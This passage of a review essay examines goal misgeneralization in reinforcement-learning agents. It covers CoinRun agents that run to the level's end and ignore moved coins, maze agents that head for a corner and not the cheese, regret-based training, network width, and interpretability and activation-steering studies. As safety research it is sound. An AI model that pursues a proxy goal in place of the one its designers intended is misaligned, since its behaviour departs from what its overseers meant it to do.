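Ordinary training in the corner game used about 1.6 million levels, with 256 new ones in each round of 32,768 timesteps. At a share of 1%, about 16,000 of them had moved cheese, and that wasn't enough. ACCEL sampled a similar number of levels, so at 0.001% it would have come across only about 16 with moved cheese, but its edits turned these into a large part of what the agent trained on. The outcome therefore depends on how much of its training an agent spends on distinguishing levels, and the number of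 such levels in the training set is a poor guide to that.

Longer training made up for a low share only in some cases. In the game where the cheese is usually on a dish, ordinary training at a share of 0.1% gradually overcame the problem when it continued beyond 200 million timesteps. At lower shares, agents trained for 1.5 billion timesteps still did worse than most of the regret-based methods did within 200 million. The regret-based methods need extra play to estimate regret, which roughly doubled the time per training run, from 40 to 80 minutes in the two cheese games.

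### Where the search for regret fails

Nobody knows the best possible return on each level of a complicated game, so researchers estimate regret as the highest return an agent has achieved on a level minus its current average. This worked reasonably well in the two cheese games but badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 3 keys and 10 chests on most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests on distinguishing levels. Because chests are rare on the distinguishing levels, an agent seldom opens many of them by luck. The highest return it has achieved is then too low an estimate of the best possible return, so the estimated regret is too small and the method passes over levels it should keep.

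The search has to select levels by regret, not just by low scores. An impossible maze gives a low score but no regret, because no agent could do better. The researchers tried methods that select the levels with the lowest returns. In the corner game, about 80% of the levels these methods stored were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents then learned almost nothing and did badly even with the cheese in its usual place.

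The share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needs also depends on how the game presents the proxy. In the dish game, the agent's input consists of several grids. The researchers marked the dish in six of them but the cheese in only one, to encourage agents to rely on the dish. When they marked the dish in only one grid, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the proxy at low shares of distinguishing levels. The 1% threshold in this game is therefore partly a result of how the researchers marked the dish.

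*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a classic theory of Pavlovian conditioning that describes a similar competition between cues in animals, which learn little about a cue if other cues already predict the reward. It also cites work on "gradient starvation", a tendency of neural networks to stop learning about some features once others are enough to fit the training data. Something like this may happen in CoinRun, where running right already earns nearly all the reward.

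### Variation that designers do not foresee

The researchers moved the coin because they already suspected that agents would head for the end of the level. One objection is that this doesn't help with proxies nobody has thought of. Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty with adding variety to training, and they point to failures in image classification, a simpler task. One system for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another, for detecting pneumonia, gave more positive results for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. The designers had not deliberately varied rulers or hospitals independently of disease.

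The objection is right that more levels from the same generator won't help, but designers don't always have to foresee every case. Agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level went for coins anywhere in it. Designers can't rely on this, though, because in Maze, agents trained with a modest range of cheese positions still relied on location.

Searching by regret also reduces the need for foresight, since designers don't have to know which proxy an agent has learned. But they still need a way to produce levels that expose it. When neither the training generator nor ACCEL's edits moved the cheese, ACCEL could not find any such levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese at random, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization, even though the generator itself produced no distinguishing levels. In standard CoinRun, a search for high regret could not reveal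 that an agent was ignoring the coin unless someone first made the coin's position variable.

That is easier than predicting what an agent will learn, because designers can vary many features without knowing which ones matter. In a game, designers can list most of them. Shah and colleagues argue that outside games, many conditions always stay fixed throughout training and nobody thinks to vary them. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, and that keeps booking restaurants when she would rather meet by video call. A program written in 2019 to generate training situations would probably not have included a pandemic.

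Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. This is trivially true in CoinRun, because touching the coin earns 10 points wherever it is. In less artificial tasks, designers are most likely to specify the reward badly for unusual situations. If they do, training harder on those situations would teach the agent the wrong thing more thoroughly.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable systems will also be better at finding the situations in which an agent goes wrong. Their results only partly support this. The more flexible method did best when it had exact regrets, but in Keys and Chests, with estimated regrets, its flexibility seems to have made it go further wrong than the simpler method did.

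If designers can't produce the right situations in advance, they might still use information an agent gathers in the new setting. Armstrong and colleagues tried this with ACE, an algorithm owned by Aligned AI, a company where some of them work. After training with the coin at the end, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. ACE compared images from these levels with images from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. With the coin as its reward, the agent trained for another 100,000 timesteps and collected 71.70% of coins, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Without the human choice, an agent that pursued the average of both rewards collected 65.42%.

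The extra training lasted 100,000 timesteps, compared with 200 million for the original training. This suggests that the agent already had most of the skills it needed to reach moved coins, as Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires, although Armstrong and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network. The evidence for ACE is limited because the algorithm is proprietary and the study covers only one game. ACE also works only if the proposed rewards include the right goal and someone can recognize it from an image.

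An agent could also ask for help when it is unsure. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all do well on the training data, and handing control to a person when the models disagree. For this to work in CoinRun, at least one model would need to go for the coin, and ordinary training might never produce one that does. And if the system acts only when all its models agree, it may ask for help so often that it is little use.

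## Whether network width affects which goal is learned

When the reward doesn't separate two goals, Shah and colleagues say that which one an agent learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and training algorithm, and on random effects such as the network's initial weights. Width could be one source of inductive bias, so a wider network might pursue a different goal from a narrow one after the same training. Knowing how much an agent's goal varies by chance alone helps in judging how large this effect could be, and the best evidence on that variation comes from mazes in which an agent has to choose between a colour and a shape.

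### Colour, shape and the random seed

The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. This suggests a bias toward colour, but in many of those trials the agent may have seen only one of the two objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the agent often couldn't see the red line, because Procgen shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time.

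Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze, always 5 × 5 squares with no dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colours that stayed visible. A training run took about 40 GPU-minutes instead of 40 GPU-hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In most experiments, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels, and tested each on 1,000 new mazes. An agent on its way to one object accidentally steps on the other in about 20% of mazes, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

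Most agents trained on a yellow line again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the same agents were given a choice between the yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

This is probably because the agent receives its picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid. If it relies on the red grid, it can't see a green line and goes for the gem. If it relies on the green grid, it can see both objects, and its choice must depend on something else, possibly shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour comes mainly from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

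The researchers tested this with 100 new agents on black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice should predict whether it prefers a yellow gem to a red line, and it explained 56% of the variation, so colour channels are a large part of the explanation but not all of it. In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents on a red line, which shows up in only one channel on black. These agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

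They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also looked for outliers across 22 measurements per agent, so a few were to be expected. Even so, the same training procedure can evidently produce capable agents that pursue different goals. One would therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of width by comparing one wide agent with one narrow agent.

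*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports that other maze agents relied more on shape than on colour. These agents learned to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then had to choose between pairs of other objects. Their choices were fairly consistent, since scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more popular object in 90% of the others. The agents all used a version of Nature-CNN, while Ramanauskas and Şimşek used IMPALA, so the type of network may explain the different result. But the mazes, colours and image sizes also differed, and neither study varied the network.

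### Arguments that width changes the goal

One argument for an effect concerns what a network is able to represent:

1. Going for the coin is more complex than going right, because the agent has to recognize the coin, work out where it is and sometimes turn back.
2. A narrow network doesn't have enough channels for this on top of the skills it needs to survive.
3. A wider network does, so it is more likely to learn to go for the coin.

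The second premise is doubtful for these networks. OpenAI's CoinRun-Platforms agents used the IMPALA network at standard width, with added memory, and learned to collect coins scattered around a level. That network seems to have had enough capacity to represent the coin as a goal, though some of the agents' success may have come from exploring thoroughly. The premise is more plausible for much narrower networks. The third premise also has a gap, because a network that can represent a goal won't necessarily learn it. Extra channels also let a network represent more complicated proxies.

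A better argument is about the order in which a network learns features:

1. Once an agent earns nearly all the available reward, it has little left to gain from learning another feature.
2. The features it learns first therefore have a large influence on its goal.
3. Width changes how quickly a network learns some features relative to others.
4. Width therefore changes which goal the agent learns.

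*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* provides some evidence for the second premise. In its experiments, many agents trained on one object and then on another. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the training order sometimes changed their final preferences considerably. But a mathematical model that ignored the order predicted preferences almost as well as one that included it, so order probably accounts for only a small part of the variation.

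The main model in that study shows what width would have to change. It gives each feature a saliency, which determines how quickly an agent comes to value it. The researchers fitted the model to colours and shapes, so applying it to CoinRun is only an illustration. Let s_c be the saliency of the coin and s_e that of the right-hand end. Suppose the two always occur together in training, the agent values neither at first, and learning about one has no direct effect on the other. The coin's share of the value the agent learns is then

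$$\text{coin's share} = \frac{s_c^2}{s_c^2 + s_e^2}$$

Saliency is squared in the model because it affects both how fast the underlying variable grows and how strongly that variable influences behaviour. Training stops adding value when the two together are worth enough to the agent.

If the end is three times as salient as the coin, the coin gets 10% of the value. If widening the network doubles the saliency of the coin alone, its share rises to 31%. If widening doubles both, the share stays at 10%. So showing that wider networks learn faster in Procgen isn't enough to show that they learn a different goal. For the goal to change, width has to change how fast they learn about the coin relative to the end.

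It is hard to predict which feature a wider network would favour. A wider first layer starts with more random filters, so it is more likely to have one that responds to the coin's colour or outline, but also one that responds to the end wall. More filters might also reduce the effect of chance in the initial weights. Agents with wide networks would then resemble each other more, even if the average agent pursued the same goal as before.

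### The argument that extra capacity brings no pressure

The argument against an effect builds on the fact that PPO learns only from reward:

1. On ordinary CoinRun levels, the reward doesn't favour the coin over the right-hand end.
2. Widening the network changes what it can compute but not which behaviour earns reward.
3. Widening therefore creates no pressure to pursue the coin instead of the end.

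This is a sound reason not to expect greater width alone to correct the goal. But width could still affect which goal is learned, because training can favour one of two goals even when both are equally rewarded. In the colour experiments, for example, the reward gave agents no reason to prefer the red channel to the green one, yet many came to rely on one of them.

The argument also doesn't apply if some training levels distinguish the goals. In the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training can end with the proxy goal if α, the share of distinguishing levels, is no larger than ε, the shortfall from the best average return. A wider network may get closer to the best return in the same number of timesteps, which makes ε smaller. Suppose α is 1% and widening the network reduces ε from 2% to 0.5%. A policy that fails on every distinguishing level loses one percentage point on average, which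 is within the 2% margin but outside the 0.5% margin. If α is zero, that policy loses nothing in training, however small ε becomes.

A wider network could therefore learn more from a few levels with moved coins, even if width makes no difference when no coins are moved. However, if the training set is small, a wide network might memorize what to do on those few levels.

### Predictions for widths 1, 2 and 4

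These arguments make different predictions for agents at one, two and four times the standard width. A useful measure from the invisible-coin test is how many more coins an agent collects when it can see them than when it can't. This comparison matters because agents with wider networks may survive longer and so touch more coins by accident.

| Argument | Coin always at the end in training | A few moved coins in training |
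|---|---|---|
| Wider networks can represent the coin goal | Difference grows with width until the network is large enough | Difference grows with width until the network is large enough |
| Width changes which features come first | Difference changes with width, in an unknown direction | Same, but reward now favours the coin |
| Extra capacity brings no pressure | Difference is about the same at all three widths | Difference may grow with width |

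If the difference still grows with width when the coin is always at the end in training, that would count against the simplest version of the no-pressure argument, in which the two goals are equally easy to learn at every width. It wouldn't show whether capacity or the order of learning was responsible. Adding networks at a quarter and half of the standard width would help tell these apart, since a shortage of capacity should matter most in the narrowest networks.

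### What existing experiments show

A limited search found no study from 2022 to 2026 that varies the size of a reinforcement-learning agent's network and measures which goal the agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues report only one network design for their Procgen agents, and the agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* all have 4.8 million parameters. In 2022, Shah and colleagues called for research on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale, and the question still seems open for reinforcement-learning agents.

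*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) provides one indirect clue. It examines an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. The agent's network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, so it was probably an IMPALA network at about four times the standard width. The agent still ignored the cheese in some mazes and went to the top-right corner.

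A wide network can therefore still show goal misgeneralization, at least in Maze. One can't tell whether width made the problem better or worse without comparing the agent to a narrower one trained on the same levels. The agent also pursued different goals in different mazes, so width might change how often it pursues each goal without replacing one goal with another.

Shah and colleagues also remark that greater scale (larger models, more training data or more computing power) often helps with robustness problems. The remark comes in a discussion of more varied training data, and two of the techniques they mention, pretraining and domain randomization, expose a model to more situations. Some of the benefit may therefore come from variety rather than size. Robustness also includes competence, which wider networks can improve without changing the goal.

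Their own examples include a very large model that misgeneralizes. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables and then calculate an answer. The instructions told it to answer once all the values were known. When the researchers asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model still asked for the value of 6 before answering. It seems to have learned that it should always ask something first. Gopher learned this from a prompt and not from reinforcement learning, and the test included no smaller model. The example shows that a very large model can still misgeneralize, but not whether size makes the problem more or less common.

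### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would be to train CoinRun agents at widths 1, 2 and 4 while varying both the number of training levels, N, and the share of those levels with moved coins, α. The test could use three values of each, including α = 2%, which was enough for Langosco and colleagues. The table gives the number of levels with moved coins for each combination of N and α.

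| Training levels (N) | α = 0 | α = 0.2% | α = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |

Two of these combinations have 200 levels with moved coins, which make up 2% of the training set in one and 0.2% in the other. Comparing the two would show whether the share or the number of such levels matters more, and whether that depends on network width. The sets of 500 levels would show whether wide networks memorize the levels with moved coins.

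The agents would need to train on the same levels at every width, with separate seeds for the levels and the initial weights. Otherwise, a lucky set of levels could look like an effect of width. The learning rate would follow OpenAI's rule for wider networks. Researchers would save copies of each agent during training to compare agents of different widths at the same score on ordinary held-out levels. If wide agents went for the coin more often than narrow ones after 200 million timesteps, but not at equal scores, the likely explanation would be that wide agents learn faster.

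With ten runs for each of the 27 combinations, the experiment would need 270 runs. Langosco and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours per run on a V100, an older Nvidia chip, which gives a total of 8,100 GPU-hours. The actual total depends on the width of the network they used for that figure. If it was four times the standard width, as in the maze agent, 8,100 is an overestimate, because narrower networks need less computation. If it was the standard width, runs at widths 2 and 4 could take up to about 4 and 15 times as long, and the total could reach about 54,000 GPU-hours. The total would probably be lower than that, because running the game takes the same time at any width.

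The most informative part, training ten agents at each width on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end, takes much less compute. It would need 30 runs, or 900 GPU-hours at the reported rate. Suppose the extra coins that agents collect by sight, as a percentage of test levels, vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ten agents per width would then be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 13 points between two widths, but a smaller difference could go unnoticed. Ten agents would also have only a 2% chance of including an outlier as rare as Agent-439.

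Researchers could look for smaller effects in the simplified maze by training 100 agents at each of the three widths. At 40 GPU-minutes a run, this would take about 200 GPU-hours, or more if wider networks train more slowly. They could then test whether width changes the average preference between colour and shape, and whether agents with wider networks differ less from seed to seed. This couldn't replace the CoinRun experiment, because width may affect the choice between two visible objects differently from the choice between a coin and a direction.

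## What the policy, the value function and the internal features respond to

When a CoinRun agent runs past a moved coin, its behaviour shows what the policy responds to, but the value function may respond to something else. The convolutional network that the policy and value function share may also contain channels that respond to coins, even if the agent never detours to collect one. An agent can therefore appear to pursue different things depending on which part of it one examines.

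### The value function and the end wall

Langosco and colleagues examined an agent trained on CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the end. They compared the values it predicted for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The predicted value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The value function had come to rely on the end of the level rather than the coin.

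Levels end at a tall wall, so the researchers also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the character ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, even though the predicted value peaked just left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. The true rate of stopping at the wall is therefore probably below about 3%.

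Langosco and colleagues conclude that the value function favours the wall while the policy pursues "move right". The test clearly shows that the two differ, but it gives weaker evidence about what the policy pursues. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent never had to stop at the end wall and never saw it from the other side. An agent that had learned to run toward the wall might also keep moving right after passing through it. A stricter test would start the character with the end wall on its left and open ground on its right.

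### How the policy and the value function come apart

PPO uses the value function's predictions to train the policy, so one might expect the two to favour the same thing. The link between them is the advantage, PPO's estimate of how much better a move turned out than expected. Langosco and colleagues used a standard estimate that mixes actual rewards with predictions:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, r_{t+l} \;+\; \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, V(x_{t+l+1}) \;-\; V(x_t)$$

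The first sum contains the rewards the agent later received, and the second contains the predicted values of the situations it later reached. The constant λ sets the balance between them. With the settings used, λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.999, the reward for a coin 50 timesteps ahead is scaled down to about 7% of its size in the first sum. Most of the credit for a move that early comes from predicted values along the way, so the value function strongly influences which moves PPO reinforces.

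The value function influences the policy only in situations that occur in training. In those situations, moving right usually brings the character closer to the wall and raises the predicted value, so PPO reinforces moving right. The policy can learn this without responding to the wall. Information about the wall is more useful for the value function's prediction, which depends on how much of the level is left. After training, the policy chooses actions without input from the value function, so a high predicted value at the wall can't keep the agent there.

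This account fits the results, but no one has tested it directly. Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference between the policy and the value function to differing inductive biases. They also point out that an agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its value function had learned the right one.

The value function can also affect training when it serves many levels and can't tell them apart, a case that Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) study in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*. In one of their examples, an agent chooses among three actions, which earn 1, 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy level and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on a hard one. If the agent chooses at random, the average reward is 0.9 on the easy level and 0.2 on the hard one, so a shared value function predicts 0.55 for both. Training then makes the worst action on the easy level more likely, because its reward of 0.8 is higher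 than predicted, and the best action on the hard level less likely, because its reward of 0.4 is lower than predicted.

These errors cancel on average. Liu and colleagues prove that in this simple setting, training ends with the best action whether or not the value function is shared, although the policy can get there by a very different path. The proof assumes that a single action is best on every level, so it doesn't cover the choice in ordinary CoinRun between going for the coin and going for the end, which are equally good. The path that training takes could then affect which of the two an agent learns.

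### What separate networks encode

Choosing actions and predicting reward require different information. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent can choose correctly if it knows only whether the current part is defective, but to predict its future reward it needs to know how many parts are left, which varies from level to level. If its network kept only the information needed for prediction, the agent could not determine which parts to accept.

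They then trained PPO agents on Procgen with separate networks for the policy and the value function. Compared with a shared network, the policy network held less information about which level the agent was in, and the value network held more. The table shows how three other kinds of information changed.

| Information in the network's output | Policy's network | Value function's network |
|---|---|---|
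| How much reward is still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one timestep to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two situations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The policy's network specialized in information about actions, while the value function's network specialized in how a situation develops over time. The policy's network also gained information about future reward, although nothing trained it to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the situations the agent encounters. The value function affects which moves PPO reinforces, and the agent ends up in places where the picture contains more information about future reward. The fraction of this information that the policy's network extracted did not change significantly.

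These measurements come from ordinary levels and don't show whether either network responds to a particular object, such as a coin. They do make the result of the permeable-wall test less surprising. Langosco and colleagues' agents had a shared convolutional network followed by separate layers for the policy and the value function, which could still use the shared features differently.

Information about level identity seems to help the value function and harm the policy. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes six PPO agents, each with a single network for the policy and value function, that trained on between 200 and 10,000 Procgen levels. Agents trained on more levels predicted value less accurately but generalized better. This fits the earlier explanation that the policy picks up details of particular levels through the shared network.

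During training, Liu and colleagues gave the value function a number identifying the current level. The policy received only the usual picture, so it couldn't use the number to memorize levels. The better of their two designs raised the average normalized return on 600 unseen levels per game by 40.8% across the 16 Procgen games.

### Features in a CoinRun network

To find out which objects a CoinRun network detects, interpretability researchers in 2020 trained an agent for about 2 billion timesteps and examined the third of its five convolutional layers. They first measured how much each activation, a single number in that layer's output, contributed to the predicted value:

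$$\text{contribution} = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

A(x) stands for the layer's activations on picture x, and F is the rest of the network, which turns them into a predicted value. ⊙ means that each activation is multiplied by its own integral. In effect, the method raises all activations gradually from zero to their actual levels and adds up how much each one changes the prediction. This is a form of attribution, which divides a network's output among the things that produced it.

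The researchers then reduced the layer's channels to a few features and looked at the game images that each feature responded to most strongly. Some features clearly corresponded to objects, such as saws, coins and enemies moving left.

To check these labels, the researchers changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one feature, and had the agent play 10,000 levels. Without the saw feature, the agent's losses to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. Without the feature for enemies moving left, losses to those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%. The features therefore affected what the agent did. But when the researchers made the saws invisible in the game, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways to detect saws besides that feature.

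The researchers found clear, interpretable features only in agents trained on many levels. With 100 training levels, the features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects, and the predicted value rose so smoothly that the network seemed to have memorized how many timesteps were left. These results led to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the layer that located objects had the clearest features.

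To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven sets of levels. Two researchers independently scored eight features of each agent on whether each feature responded consistently to the same objects and affected the predicted value in a sensible way. The table gives averages calculated from the published scores.

| Training levels (N) | Held-out score (%) | Interpretable features (%) | Lowest and highest rating (%) |
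|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 | 70–96 |

All of these agents solved more than 99% of their training levels. From 1,000 levels on, held-out scores and interpretability rose together until both levelled off. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the held-out score rose by 11 points, but the features showed no sign of becoming clearer. The ratings are subjective. One researcher rated 53% of the features interpretable in an agent trained on 100 levels, while the other rated only 9%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

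### Seeing the coin and going for it

A clear coin feature shows that the network detects coins, but not that the agent pursues them. In the 2020 agent, the feature influenced the predicted value. At one point, a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall activated the feature, and the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single timestep. This is evidence about the value function only, because the policy might have chosen the same action without the false detection.

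Researchers found, by removing features, that the agent used its saw and enemy features to survive. They did not report the same test for coins. On ordinary levels it would have revealed little, because an agent that runs right will reach the coin whether or not it detects it. The test would be more informative on levels where the coin has been moved. If removing the coin feature made the agent collect fewer coins, the feature was helping to steer it, but if the number stayed the same, the agent was probably detecting coins without going for them.

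The diversity hypothesis doesn't establish whether the agent pursues the coin either. Added levels also have the coin at the end, so a clear coin feature can develop even if the agent always runs for the end. For the 2020 agent, coins never appeared in the left half of the picture, because the character always approached them from the left. The coin feature also responded strongly to a white square in the corner of the screen that showed the character was moving right at full speed. The label "coin" therefore describes only part of what the feature responded to, and only in situations like those in training.

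One objection to this evidence is that attribution maps are hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues made theirs by measuring how sensitive the predicted value was to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the signs of the effects often made little sense. For example, saws sometimes seemed to raise the predicted value. The researchers acknowledge this and rely only on the size of the effects. From the maps alone, they conclude that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

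The strange signs may come from the same ambiguity that allows goal misgeneralization. Suppose the predicted chance of success should rise by 2 points when the end of a level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both rules predict correctly on every training level, because the coin and the wall always appear together there, and their predictions differ only when the two appear separately. A negative sign for the wall could therefore accurately describe the network.

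The main finding about the policy and the value function doesn't depend on attribution maps, which are difficult to read. The comparison of 950 images measures the predicted value directly, with and without the coin, and the permeable-wall test uses predicted values and the agent's movements.

The 2020 agent's predictions rose when it saw a false coin, which still conflicts somewhat with the finding that the predictions of Langosco and colleagues' agent did not depend on coins. The difference may arise because the 2020 agent played the original CoinRun, had a different network and trained for ten times as long. An effect of 3 points might also be too small to show up in an average over varied images.

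### Cheese channels in a maze agent

Better evidence comes from changing a feature and watching where the agent goes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* does this for an agent trained with cheese only in the top-right part of the maze. Before any such change, the agent reached the cheese in 71% of 5,239 new mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner split.

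A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would go for the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the top-right corner or to the point where the paths split.

The study also suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of cheese, because straight-line distance seemed to matter in addition to the number of steps. The evidence for this is weaker, since leaving straight-line distance out of the model lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points, and the effect of this distance was sometimes zero or reversed in similar agents trained on other cheese regions.

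About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, had high activations at the cheese's position. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

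The researchers could also steer the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a cheese channel, to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This shows that the policy uses the cheese signal to decide where to go, which the CoinRun attributions could not show for coins.

But the agent sometimes ignored the false signal, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was harder to steer to places far from the path to the top-right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese. An agent can evidently detect the cheese, respond to it in some mazes and still head for the corner in others.

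In another experiment, the researchers recorded the layer's activations for a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activations while the agent played. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. In most of the mazes they show, it behaved as if the cheese weren't there, so the change may have stopped it from detecting the cheese rather than making it less inclined to go to it. Adding the difference did not change how often the agent went for the cheese.

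Comparing a maze with a version whose open path reached further toward the top right gave a similar difference for the corner. Adding this difference drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. Adding the corner difference while subtracting the cheese difference produced both effects. The two goals seem to depend on parts of the network's activity that can be changed separately.

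### A Heist agent with several targets

Other researchers extended this work to Heist, where an agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach the gem. They trained a smaller network on unlimited levels, then placed the agent in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so the keys were useless and the agent could go straight to the gem. It took the blue key first in 93% of trials. As in Keys and Chests, the agent pursued objects that had been useful in training even when they no longer helped it get the reward.

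In this network's first layer, some channels responded specifically to the blue key, the red key or the gem, but in later layers the objects shared channels. When the researchers swapped the object at the end of a corridor, the same channels responded in nearly the same pattern but at a different overall level. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent went for the green key first in 94% of trials, and when they subtracted 5.8 from every activation in the same layer, it went for the red key first in 52%. The agent could still find its way through the maze, so the change affected its choice of target more than its ability to navigate.

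The researchers explain this by how activations change during a level. Places the agent still has to visit show up as strongly negative regions, which rise toward zero as it collects each object. Raising all the activations may therefore make them resemble those from later in the level, after the agent has taken the blue key. This doesn't explain why lowering them leads the agent to the red key, which the researchers were also unsure about.

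To test the explanation, the researchers set these channels' activations to zero in three arms of the maze, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. It still avoided the altered arms when they shuffled the objects. The channels therefore seem to mark where the agent should go next, regardless of which object is there.

The experiment with zeroed regions is stronger evidence than the one with added constants, because zero is within the normal range of these activations. Large constants can push a network into states that never occur in play, and the agent may then change direction for reasons unrelated to how it normally chooses a target. Most of the detailed results also come from one saved version of one small network. The maze agent had channels about halfway through its network that tracked a particular object, while the Heist agent's later layers used the same channels for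 several objects. Finding a coin channel in one CoinRun agent, or failing to find one, would therefore be weak evidence about how another agent represents its target.
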